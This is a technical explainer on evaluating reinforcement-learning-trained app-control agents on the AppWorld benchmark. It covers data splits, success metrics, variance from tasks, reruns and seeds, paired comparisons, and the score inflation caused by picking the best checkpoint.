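# Evaluating LLM agents on multi-step app-control tasks: choosing checkpoints on a dev split, normal and challenge tests, and best-of-seed scores

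## App-control tasks, data splits and sources of randomness

A language-model agent is a large language model that can operate software. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output as text, and the model reads that output before writing its next command. App-control agents work this way in mail, payment, music and shopping apps to do tasks for a user, such as repaying a debt or tidying a playlist. Researchers now often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a set of tasks many times and a training algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

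Most papers that train app-control agents report results on AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark (a fixed collection of tasks with automatic grading). They usually train on a few dozen tasks, pick one version of the model by its score on a small development or "dev" split, and then report its scores on two held-out tests. A score such as "71% of tasks solved" depends on the agent's ability, on chance, and on choices that vary between papers.

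### One task from request to verdict

AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including email, a phone, a file system, a music service and the payment app Venmo, and fills them with the data of about a hundred fictional people. The agent operates the apps by writing short pieces of Python rather than using a screen. Its code can call 457 APIs, functions that each do one thing, such as searching text messages or creating a payment.

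Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, show a run on one dev task by an agent they had trained at Apple. The user, Matthew, owes Kristin money because she paid for his groceries while his cards were not working. He wants the agent to send her what he owes, with the note "Groceries", and then text her "It is done." The prompt contains the request, the date, and Matthew's name, email address and phone number. The agent has to find the amount in his text messages and look up his passwords, Kristin's number and the documentation for each interface.

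The agent begins by listing the phone app's functions and reading the documentation for two of them. Its first login fails because the phone number has an extra digit, and its second succeeds. It then searches the messages by entering "Kristin" in a field that only takes phone numbers, and gets another error. It finds her number in the contacts, searches again, and gets the messages that give the amount, $54. Without further errors, it finds Kristin's Venmo account, reads how to create a payment, sends the $54 with the note, reads how to send a text, and sends it. The run takes 17 interactions, each consisting of a block of code and its printed output. Many runs are longer; *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions dozens of turns.

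Runs are graded by automatic checks, not by someone reading the transcript. The checks compare the final state of the apps with what it should be, and Chen and colleagues list three kinds: the requested changes happened, nothing else changed, and, where the task calls for an answer, the answer is right. The run on Kristin's task passed all ten of its checks. The same agent was also asked to download the songs in a user's library that the user had liked. It downloaded all the liked songs, including ones outside the library, and passed four of six checks. That counts as a failure, with no partial credit. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that a run also fails if the agent reaches the turn limit, or fills the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at once), before marking the task as complete.

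### The four splits

AppWorld has 250 scenarios, each with three variants that have similar instructions but different details, for 750 tasks in all. The scenarios are divided into four splits.

| Split | Scenarios, as first reported | Tasks, as first reported | Tasks usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 35 | 105 | 90 |
| Dev | 20 | 60 | 57 |
| Normal test | 56 | 168 | 168 |
| Challenge test | 139 | 417 | 417 |

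The normal test resembles the training tasks, while the challenge test has more complex tasks and involves apps absent from training.

Anyone who reads two or three of these papers will notice that the counts disagree. The original description of the benchmark gives 105 training and 60 dev tasks, but as Chen and colleagues noted in early 2025, only 90 and 57 are available to use. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) reports the same gap, and *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) and *ProCredit* (2026) simply give the usable numbers. *HyperAgent* (2026) still has the original ones. Pu and colleagues combine 90 training tasks with 60 dev tasks. And Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, drop two more dev tasks because of bugs in their definitions, which leaves them 55. (They also count ten apps, where most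 papers count nine.)

All the papers agree on the 168 and 417 test tasks, so the confusion does not directly affect the headline scores. How a paper uses the training and dev splits matters more. *When Should Agents Think?* trains on both, 147 tasks in total, which leaves no dev split for choosing between versions of its model. Chen and colleagues train on only 72 tasks because adding the hardest of the three difficulty levels hurt performance. Pu and colleagues train on all 90 training tasks, including the hardest.

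### Two ways of counting success

Task goal completion (TGC) is the share of tasks whose final state passes every check. Scenario goal completion (SGC) is the share of scenarios in which all three variants pass.

In a test with four scenarios of three variants each (twelve tasks), one agent might solve every variant of three scenarios and none of the fourth. Another might solve every variant of one scenario and two of the three variants in each of the others. Both solve nine tasks, so both have a TGC of 75%, but the first has an SGC of 75% and the second has an SGC of 25%. *SkillForge* (2026) accordingly uses TGC to measure capability on single tasks and SGC to measure consistency.

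SGC can't exceed TGC, because a scenario counts as complete only when all three of its tasks are solved. The gap between them depends on how the failures are spread across scenarios. If successes were spread randomly across tasks, an agent with a TGC of 71.3% would complete all three variants of a scenario about 36% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured an SGC of 53.6% at that TGC on the normal test, so the agent tends to solve or fail variants of the same scenario together.

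TGC and SGC can also change by quite different amounts. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, trained an agent to save useful functions from one task and reuse them in the next. On the normal test, TGC rose from 69.2% for their baseline to 72.0%, and SGC rose from 51.8% to 60.7%. However, their default evaluation used the test set's scenario labels to decide which saved functions the agent could reuse. The three variants of a scenario were therefore no longer separate attempts, so the resulting SGC is not quite comparable to that of an agent that starts each task afresh.

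### How one training run produces many models

Reinforcement learning changes a model a little at a time. In each iteration, Chen and colleagues draw 40 training tasks at random, and the current model attempts each of them six times. An attempt's reward is the fraction of checks it passes, so the song download above would have earned two thirds as a training task. (Pu and colleagues reward only attempts that pass every check.) The algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the other five attempts at the same task. A perfect attempt gets +0.6 if the others average 0.4, and an attempt below the others' average gets a negative number. The algorithm updates the model's weights to make the tokens (word fragments) in positive attempts more likely and those in negative attempts less likely, and the next iteration starts from the updated model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one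 point in this process. Xu and colleagues save one per iteration. Chen and colleagues' best run went through some 90 iterations in 42 hours, so a single training run can produce dozens of slightly different models, any of which could be chosen for the test.

### Why a score could have come out differently

Four things move a score, and it pays to keep them apart, because the remedy for one does nothing for the others.

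AppWorld's 168 normal test tasks are a sample of all the requests that people might make of such apps, and other authors would have written other tasks. The mix of difficulty alone affects scores. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts 57 tasks of level 1, 48 of level 2 and 63 of level 3 in the normal test, and the small models in that study solved at most 1.6% of the level-3 tasks. Such a model would score only about 63% even if it solved every easier task, and it would score higher if the test had fewer hard tasks. Some tasks are also flawed. Besides the two buggy dev tasks, Chen and colleagues found a training scenario whose three variants the untrained model never solved in hours of attempts, and they suspect that its instructions leave something out. The choice of tasks matters when inferring how an agent would do outside the benchmark, but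 not when comparing two papers that use the same 168 tasks.

The model's sampling is another source of randomness. A language model computes probabilities for the next token and picks one at random according to them, so the same checkpoint rarely writes the same code twice. Chen and colleagues ran one trained agent 100 times on a single training task. It succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those successes had a sequence of interface calls that no other run shared. The runs took from 12 to 33 calls. Because of such differences, two evaluation runs, each a single pass of the same checkpoint over the same set of tasks, will usually give slightly different scores. Papers that average scores over k evaluation runs call the result mean@k.

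Repeating an evaluation doesn't measure the variation caused by the training seed, the random starting number of one complete training run. The seed affects which tasks come up in each iteration and what the model samples while attempting them, and every later update builds on the earlier ones. Two training runs with the same recipe but different seeds therefore produce different models. "Three seeds" means three separate training runs, and *ProCredit*, for instance, gives the mean and standard deviation over three. Even with the same seed, a training run may not be fully reproducible. To avoid waiting for a few slow attempts, Chen and colleagues start the update once 90% of the attempts are in, with at least four per task. Which attempts the model learns from then depends partly on how fast the machines ran.

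The last source of variation is the setup, which is more a matter of choice than of chance. It includes the turn limit, the context length and the temperature, which controls how often unlikely tokens appear in the output. Pu and colleagues tested one checkpoint with two different limits on turns and context. With 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens of context, it averaged 79.5% on the normal test and 54.6% on the challenge test over four evaluation runs. With 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens, it averaged 83.2% and 66.1%. Xu and colleagues allow 50 turns but 65,536 tokens, and start with an evaluation temperature of 0.1, while Pu and colleagues use 0.6. The two papers' scores therefore reflect differences in setup as well as in training method.

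Numerical precision is also part of the setup, and it is easier to overlook. Training programs commonly store numbers in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16, which covers a wider range of values, or FP16, which has three more bits of precision. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* reports that the variety of a model's output collapsed during training with one algorithm, but grew after the researchers switched to FP16 and removed a rounding step. The rounding had affected the treatment of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. The paper suggests that precision, rather than the algorithms themselves, may have caused some collapses in earlier work. More evaluation runs or seeds would not have exposed this, because they would all have used the same number format.

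### The procedure in order

1. Train. Researchers start from an existing model and run reinforcement learning on the training split, saving checkpoints as they go. If they want several seeds, they repeat the whole training.
2. Score the checkpoints on the dev split. Xu and colleagues make two attempts per dev task, and warn that scores from such small evaluations are noisy.
3. Choose one checkpoint from each training, normally the one with the highest dev score. Pu and colleagues are an exception: they take the checkpoint at step 90, where training ends.
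4. Test it. The chosen checkpoint attempts the normal and challenge tests, in one evaluation run or several. Test scores should play no part in the choice at step 3, and Xu and colleagues say explicitly that they use the test split only for reporting.
5. Report. Chen and colleagues give one table with five evaluation runs of a single checkpoint from the best training, and another that averages over three trainings. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* gives the mean over three seeds, the standard deviation, and the highest score that any seed reached on each test.

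## How much chance moves a score on 57, 168 or 417 tasks

Suppose an agent would solve 70% of all the requests that people might make of AppWorld's apps. A benchmark can only estimate that figure from a sample of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in any evaluation as a random draw from an unlimited pool of possible questions, and asks how far the score on the draw is likely to lie from the average over the pool. The pool is a fiction, since people wrote these tasks, but without some such assumption a score has no clear bearing on any task outside the benchmark.

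### The standard error of a percentage

A task counts as 1 if the agent passes it and 0 if it fails. If the agent passes with probability p, the average result is p, so a pass is 1 − p above average and a fail is p below. The variance is the average squared distance from p, which is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error of a score on n tasks is the square root of that, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is in the same units as the score.

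At p = 0.7, the standard error is 6.1 points on 57 tasks, 3.5 points on 168 and 2.2 points on 417. About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or within 12, 7 and 4.4 points respectively. On the dev split, two checkpoints that solve 40 and 43 of the 57 tasks differ by 5.3 points, less than one standard error. The challenge test has about two and a half times as many tasks as the normal test, but its standard error is only a little over a third smaller.

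The 1.96 comes from the normal curve, an approximation that is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT) and improves as n grows. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on it are usually much too narrow below a few hundred items. For a single agent scoring around 70%, the problem looks small. An agent that solves 40 of 57 dev tasks gets a range of 58% to 82% from the simple formula and 57% to 80% from Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small samples. The formula fails near 0% or 100%. It gives an agent that solved all 57 tasks a standard error of zero, although an agent with a true rate of 95% has about a 5% chance of solving all 57.

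### Reruns and new tasks

A score varies with the choice of tasks and with the model's sampling in each evaluation run. The agent's chance of solving a task, x, may be 0.95 for one task and 0.1 for another. Miller splits the score's variance into two parts, the variance of x between tasks divided by n and the average of x(1 − x) divided by n, where x(1 − x) is the variance of a single attempt at a task. With pass-or-fail grading, the two parts add up to p(1 − p)/n, so the standard errors above already include both sources of variance.

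The variation in a score can come entirely from which tasks are sampled or entirely from differences between runs. One agent might always solve the same 70% of tasks and never the rest. Its score on the same 168 tasks would never change between runs, but its score on a fresh sample of 168 would have a standard error of 3.5 points. Another agent might have a 70% chance of solving every task, and its score on the same 168 tasks would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

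The agent that Chen and colleagues trained averaged 71.3% on the normal test over five evaluation runs of one checkpoint, with a spread of ±1.3 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 3.5 points at that score. Variances add up, unlike standard errors, so the figures to compare are the squares, 1.7 and 12.2. Reruns therefore account for roughly a seventh of the variance (own calculation, taking the ± to be a standard deviation). The rest comes from the tasks, and rerunning doesn't reduce it. Averaging five runs lowers the standard error from 3.5 to 3.3 points, and infinitely many runs would leave it at 3.2. Treating the five runs as 840 separate results, which Miller warns against, would give 1.6 points, about half the correct figure.

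A small ± from reruns is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would do on other tasks. It indicates only what this checkpoint would score if someone ran it again on the same 168. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation from the choice of tasks data noise and the variation from reruns prediction noise, and criticises benchmarks whose error bars cover only prediction noise. He makes an exception for tests whose exact questions are what people care about, such as a driving theory test with a published question list. AppWorld hardly fits that exception, since nobody needs its particular tasks done.

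The share of variance due to reruns differs a good deal between agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one setup, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in another, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Reruns made up about a quarter of the total variance for the first agent and half for the second (own calculation). Depending on the agent, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, which is enough to produce or hide the kind of improvement many papers report.

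Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce rerun noise. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This moves the noise into the part of the variance that reruns can't reduce. In practice, some rerun noise may also remain. Bjarnason and colleagues found variation even at temperature zero, because the software that runs the models is not exactly reproducible. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% while its standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point, so the scores were no more precise and came from a much worse agent.

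### How well a few runs measure the spread

A standard deviation computed from a handful of runs is a noisy estimate too. If scores follow a normal curve, the estimated variance times k − 1, divided by the true variance, follows a known distribution for k runs (chi-squared with k − 1 degrees of freedom). It gives these 95% ranges for the true standard deviation:

| Runs | Lower end, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper end, as a multiple of the estimate |
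|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The upper ends are more worrying because three runs can easily land close together by luck, which makes the resulting ± too small.

For the agent above, the ±1.3 points measured over five runs is compatible with a true rerun standard deviation between 0.8 and 3.7 points. Based on those five runs alone, reruns could account for anywhere from a twentieth of the variance to all of it (own calculation). The best single estimate is one seventh, but it is very uncertain.

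The same problem affects papers that give a mean and a standard deviation over three training seeds. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the method's true average extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side of the mean. For a reported "70 ± 2", that interval is 65 to 75, not the 68 to 72 a reader may assume. With five seeds, it extends 1.2 standard deviations to each side.

Researchers who keep the result of every task can estimate the variance between reruns more precisely without more runs. Wang simulated five evaluation runs on 100 tasks, each a coin flip. He estimated the rerun variance once from the five total scores and once from the variation on each task separately. On identical data, the first method's estimates had about 500 times the variance of the second's. Coin flips are a favourable case, but the advantage is large enough to remain in less favourable ones. The per-task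 method works because the model samples independently on each task. A training seed changes the whole model and can shift results on many tasks together, so estimating the variation between seeds more precisely requires more training runs.

### Variants of one scenario

The 168 tasks aren't independent, although this section has treated them that way so far. They come in groups of three variants of the same scenario, and these variants tend to pass or fail together. This is why the agent that Chen and colleagues trained had an SGC of 53.6%, rather than the 36% expected if the variants were independent.

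Let ρ be the correlation between the results on two variants of the same scenario. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always pass or fail together. The variance of the sum of m results from one scenario is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times the variance of one result. The variance of the whole score is therefore p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, a multiplier that survey statisticians call the design effect. With three variants it is 1 + 2ρ, which ranges from 1 to 3. If it were 3, the normal test's 168 tasks would give no more information than 56 independent tasks.

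TGC and SGC limit ρ to a range but don't determine it, because they don't show how many of the partly solved scenarios had two passes and how many had one. If all of them had two, ρ would be 0.57. If as many as possible had one, it would be 0.24 (own calculation). The next table shows how that range affects the standard error of a 70% score, assuming that the correlation is similar on all three splits.

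| Split | Tasks | Standard error if tasks were independent | Standard error with correlated variants | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 57 | 6.1 | 7.4 to 8.9 | 27 to 38 |
| Normal test | 168 | 3.5 | 4.3 to 5.2 | 79 to 113 |
| Challenge test | 417 | 2.2 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 195 to 280 |

(Own calculation.)

The correlation also limits how much of the variance can come from reruns. The model samples afresh for each variant, so if two variants tend to pass or fail together, the tasks must be the cause. At least 24% of the single-task variance is therefore between tasks, and reruns can account for at most about three quarters of it, even if the ±1.3 is unreliable. If the ±1.3 is about right, reruns account for 7% to 9% of the score's total variance once the design effect is included, down from a seventh without it (own calculation).

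The size of this correction varies widely across other benchmarks. Miller found that it multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on one reading test, by 3 on another, and by 1.9 on a set of maths problems translated into several languages. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated a correlation of 0.74 between maths problems made from the same template, but only about 0.04 between software tasks from the same code repository. The 0.74 was calculated from averages over 16 attempts per problem, and this averaging raises the correlation by removing much of the rerun noise. The correlation between AppWorld's variants seems to fall between these two estimates.

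Qiu also measured the effect of ignoring the grouping. Scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Error bars that treated the problems as independent were the same width in both cases. With ten templates, bars that should have contained the true score 95% of the time contained it 51% of the time.

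Per-task results remove the need to guess ρ. Miller's clustered standard error takes every pair of tasks from the same scenario, multiplies their differences from the overall average, and adds the products to the ordinary variance. Pairs with the same result raise the error, and pairs with different results lower it. The method is unreliable when there are few groups. In Qiu's ten-template case, intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%. The dev split has only 19 scenarios, so taking the correlation from other agents' results may be safer. On the software tasks, ten earlier submissions were enough for Qiu to predict the spread for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

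### Two agents on the same tasks

Two agents that attempt the same 168 tasks face the same easy and hard ones, so much of the uncertainty cancels out in the difference between their scores. A three-point gap may therefore reflect a real difference between methods, even when each score has an error of four or five points.

For example, suppose agent A solves 118 of 168 tasks (70.2%) and agent B solves 126 (75.0%). If each had attempted its own random sample of tasks, the variances would add, and the difference of 4.8 points would have a standard error of 4.9 points. When both attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails affect the difference. If q is the share of such tasks, d is the difference in scores and n is the number of tasks, the variance of the difference is (q − d²)/n. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses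 this formula to compare versions of a prompt.

Suppose the agents disagree on 24 tasks, of which B alone solves 16 and A alone solves 8. The standard error is then 2.9 points. If the agents were equally good, each of the 24 would be a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would happen about 15% of the time. Now suppose that they disagree on only 12 tasks, with B ahead 10 to 2. The scores are still 70.2% and 75.0%, but a split that uneven has a probability of about 4%. The same two percentages can be fair evidence of an improvement or hardly any, and a results table with nothing but averages doesn't reveal which. (Variants cause trouble here as well. Twelve disagreements may come from only four or five scenarios, so it is better to take the difference scenario by scenario and treat the 56 differences as the data.)

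Pairing also cancels most of the noise from task difficulty when two agents are similar. That noise dominates a single score, but what remains after pairing is largely rerun noise, which averaging can reduce. Wang gives the example of a coding benchmark with 164 questions, about the size of the normal test, and models that score around 50%. With separate samples, two models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over many reruns lowers it to between 2 and 4. In another of his examples, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and were compared on 500 software tasks. The gap between them in a paired test was 1.7 standard errors, and it rose to 3.5 after he averaged each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints.

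Five evaluation runs per agent therefore help a lot in judging whether one agent is better than a closely related one, but little in estimating how good an agent is in general. I would give this result more weight than any other in the section, though it depends on having per-task results for both agents.

Even paired tests need a fair number of tasks. Using plausible but invented inputs, Miller calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points requires about 969 independent questions. With more realistic sampling noise, his formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 14.4 points on 168 tasks with one run per agent, and 8.2 points with ten. On 417 tasks the figures are 9.1 and 5.2 points (own calculation from his inputs). The smallest detectable difference would be lower for closely related agents and higher if task variants are correlated.

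### The best of several equal candidates

Training produces dozens of checkpoints, sometimes from several seeds, and someone then picks the one with the highest score. None of the standard errors above accounts for the problem this selection creates.

If n checkpoints are equally good, their scores differ only by luck. When each score has probability F(x) of being at most x, the highest of the n scores is at most x with probability F(x) raised to the power n. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the average highest score is the common mean plus a constant times the standard deviation. The constant is 0.85 for three checkpoints, 1.16 for five, 1.42 for eight and 1.74 for fifteen. It keeps growing as checkpoints are added, though ever more slowly, so a team that tries more things will on average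 report a higher best score even if none of them helps.

The standard deviation in this rule covers only the error specific to each checkpoint, which Hu and Tang separate from the error that all candidates share, so it is not the 6.1 points from the start of the section. All the checkpoints attempt the same 57 dev tasks, and if those happen to be easy, every score goes up together and no checkpoint gains on another. For checkpoints that all have the same chance of solving any given task, the specific error is just the rerun noise. Scaling ±1.3 points on 168 tasks to 57 tasks gives about 2.2 points, so the best of fifteen such checkpoints would score 3.9 points too high on dev on average (own calculation). If the checkpoints were equally good overall but succeeded on different tasks, their scores would vary more and the best score would be even further too high.

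The constants also assume that scores follow a normal curve, and training results can depart from it badly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 training runs of one language model on arithmetic problems with random rewards. The model scored 13.5% before training, gained 4.5 points on average, and reached 80.0% in the best run. Under the normal rule, the best of 16 would lie 62 points above the mean only if the standard deviation were about 35 points, which makes no sense for scores that average 18% and can't go below zero (own calculation). A few runs improved a lot and most changed little. Random rewards are an odd way to train, but a mean and a standard deviation would have described these runs poorly, and nobody would have known that from three seeds.

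Researchers can avoid assuming that scores are normally distributed by working from their actual scores. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) propose reporting the expected best validation score for each number of trials, because the ranking of two methods can depend on how many trials they get. In their example, plain logistic regression beats a neural network when each gets fewer than ten trials with random settings, but loses when they get more. They estimate the curve by treating the observed scores as if they were the whole distribution. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average. For n trials, they instead find the highest score in every possible subset of n scores and average those. With invented scores of 66, 68, 69, 71 and 76, the expected best of three is 72.9 by the first method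 and 73.8 by the second. Neither method has dependable error bars. In simulations with 50 trials, Tang and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals from bootstrapping, a common resampling method, contained the true value only 70% of the time for the best of 20.

### Choosing on dev and choosing on the test

The harm from picking the highest score depends on which score is then reported. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest of several noisy scores overstates the best candidate's true value on average, unless that candidate is certain to score highest. The overstatement disappears if one sample is used to pick the winner and a separate one to score it.

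If fifteen checkpoints each have a true rate of 70% on both splits, the one that scores highest on dev will score about 74% there. On the normal test it will average 70%, because its luck on dev doesn't carry over. If the researchers instead ran all fifteen on the normal test and reported the highest score, that score would average about 72.3%, or 2.3 points above the true rate (own calculation, with rerun noise of 1.3 points). *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on model leaderboards, points out that choosing the highest observed score rewards luck along with ability, and calls this the winner's curse, a term from auction theory.

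Real checkpoints differ in quality, so choosing on dev can help. Bajgar and colleagues show that the expected test score of the dev winner is the average test score plus r × s × c, where r is the correlation between dev and test scores, s is the standard deviation of test scores between candidates, and c is a constant that depends on the number of candidates. With five candidates and s = 2 points, the gain would be 2.3 points if the correlation were perfect. They measured r on two kinds of neural network, training one 74 times and the other 370 times while changing only the seed, and found 0.10 and 0.18. At r = 0.18, the gain in the same example is 0.4 points. When they also varied the training settings of the second network, r rose to 0.83, presumably because some settings were worse and any reasonable validation set could detect that.

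A fresh test score is thus an unbiased estimate of how well the checkpoint selected on dev performs. On average, that checkpoint is worse than the best one available, because a noisy dev split sometimes picks the wrong one. Any single test score also still has the standard error shown in the table above.

Repeated selection on one small set makes the inflation worse. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a rewrite whenever it scored better on a fixed set of items, and tested the results on 600 other items. In the later rounds, the score on the selection set exceeded the held-out score by 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with 256. The 64-item set is close in size to AppWorld's dev split. But their loops build each candidate on the previous winner, unlike choosing from a finished list of checkpoints, so the 7.2 points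 show the risk rather than predict how large the inflation would be on AppWorld. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that reporting the selected winner's score gave a consistent upward bias across eleven open-weight models.

Selection can happen without an explicit list of candidates. Van Hasselt notes that a researcher who adjusts settings by hand and keeps the ones that score best is also taking a maximum. If those scores come from the normal test, its 168 tasks have become a second dev split, even if the researcher chose the final checkpoint by its dev score.

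## Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the dev split

Many researchers test the checkpoint with the best dev score rather than the last one, because agents can get worse as training goes on.

### Why more training can make an agent worse

AppWorld's training split is so small that a long run repeats the same tasks many times. In each step of training (one round of attempts followed by an update), Pu and colleagues have the model attempt all 90 tasks 32 times. Over 90 steps, that makes 2,880 attempts at every task. After about ten steps, no task fails all 32 times, and by the end 99.7% of attempts succeed. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task on which all 32 succeed. At that success rate, it can learn from at most about eight of the 90 tasks in a given step (own calculation).

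Repeated updates on the same tasks also reinforce the same successful patterns, which makes the model's output less varied. Pu and colleagues track this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and near zero when it is almost always certain. To slow the decline in variety, they add an anchor, a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the base model. They trained one run with the anchor and one without it, and the two learned almost identically for the first half. After about step 70, the entropy of the unanchored run collapsed. Its dev score stalled at 81.6%, while the anchored run kept improving to 87.3% at step 90.

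The dev scores average four attempts per task, so they vary by only about one point between reruns. That is too little to explain a gap of 5.7 points, but variation between training runs might explain it, since there was only one run of each kind. Low entropy can't fully explain the gap. Another variant, which split each batch of attempts into two updates, ended with almost the same entropy as the unanchored run (0.036 and 0.038) but scored ten points lower on dev.

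Performance can also collapse during training, which is worse than stalling. Xu and colleagues trained eight models on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, with deliberately aggressive settings, including twice the usual learning rate. The models improved at first, then got much worse and never recovered. Over the last fifth of training they averaged 40.9% on the test, compared with 75.4% for eight models trained with tuned settings. Enigmata has 161,213 training puzzles, so a late collapse can happen even with a large training set. AppWorld has a small set of training tasks, so a run there starts repeating them many times much sooner.

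Chen and colleagues' agent kept finding different solutions to the same task late in training. They argue that this kept it from settling on one solution and overfitting. One of their variants, which treated a whole attempt as a single action, was unstable and diverged.

A disappointing dev curve may also have a cause outside the model. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld runs levelled off near 47% because server faults silently corrupted the simulated apps, a problem that choosing an earlier checkpoint would not have fixed. After they made the server more reliable, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%.

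### The rules in use

The test splits are larger than the dev split and would pick a checkpoint more accurately, but the chosen checkpoint's test score would then be too high. In Xu and colleagues' Enigmata results, the highest single test score at any point among eight models trained together was 79.4%, while the model with the best dev scores averaged 78.1% on the test over the last fifth of training. The 1.3-point difference gives a rough idea of the inflation, but some of it may be real, and researchers who reported the peak could not tell how much.

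The papers that train on AppWorld use the dev split in quite different ways.

| Paper | Method | Scoring on dev | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LOOP | Checkpoints of every trained method | The best dev checkpoint of each method, with one exception |
| Wang and colleagues | SAGE | Every fifth step | The checkpoint with the highest combined TGC and SGC, at step 75 |
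| Pu and colleagues | CANOPY | Throughout training, four attempts per task | Step 90, for the main run and all variants |
| Xu and colleagues | Population-Based Post-Training | Nearly every iteration, two attempts per task | The average over eight models trained in parallel |

Chen and colleagues describe in detail how they chose one checkpoint in their comparison of LOOP with other methods. They fine-tuned a model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on the base model's successful attempts. They then scored some of the epochs five times each on the dev split and chose epoch 30, which had the highest average. After that, the model overfitted to its training examples.

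Wang and colleagues add SGC to the usual TGC, which makes sense for an agent meant to reuse what it learned on one variant of a scenario in the next. It also makes the score change in larger jumps. With 57 dev tasks in 19 scenarios, solving one more task adds 1.8 points to TGC and, if that completes a scenario, 5.3 points to SGC (own calculation). In their run, both measures peaked at step 75, so using either one alone would have led to the same checkpoint.

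### What one pass over 57 tasks can pick out

A training run evaluated every five steps up to step 75 has fifteen dev scores. If all fifteen checkpoints are equally good, with a true rate of 70% and a spread of 2.2 points between reruns, the top checkpoint's score will be about 3.9 points too high on average, as in the earlier calculation. That is about 42 tasks solved instead of 40. Running the top checkpoint on dev again takes little compute and shows how much of its score was luck.

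Scores on 57 tasks also come in steps of 1.8 points, so ties are common. In this example, two or more checkpoints would tie for the top score about half the time (own calculation). The choice between the earlier and later checkpoint could matter if the run is about to go wrong.

Now suppose that one of the fifteen checkpoints is better and solves 74% of the dev tasks on average, while the others still solve 70%. If each is scored once, the better checkpoint gets the top score only about half the time. Averaging four passes per checkpoint raises that to about 95% (own calculation). Four passes on all fifteen take 3,420 attempts, not much more than the 2,880 that Pu and colleagues use for a single training step. I would rather see four passes on fifteen checkpoints than one pass on sixty.

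However, more passes only measure performance on these 57 tasks more precisely, and a checkpoint that does better on them may not do better on others. Pu and colleagues provide some evidence on this by reporting both dev and normal test scores for the main run and six variants.

| Training | Dev | Normal test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.3 | 79.5 | 7.8 |
| Partial credit for passing some checks | 86.0 | 77.7 | 8.3 |
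| Attempts weighted equally, whatever their length | 85.1 | 74.1 | 11.0 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 83.8 | 73.5 | 10.3 |
| No anchor | 81.6 | 72.5 | 9.1 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 74.1 | 63.1 | 11.0 |
| Two updates per batch of attempts | 71.1 | 62.1 | 9.0 |

The seven training methods rank in the same order on both splits, and the correlation is 0.98 (own calculation). But these methods have dev scores up to 16 points apart. When Bajgar and colleagues changed only the seed, the correlation between dev and test scores was below 0.2. Checkpoints from one run probably fall between these two cases. Steps 10 and 80 may differ as much as two training methods do, while steps 80 and 85 may be practically the same agent. The dev split is therefore useful for ruling out bad checkpoints but unreliable for ranking the good ones.

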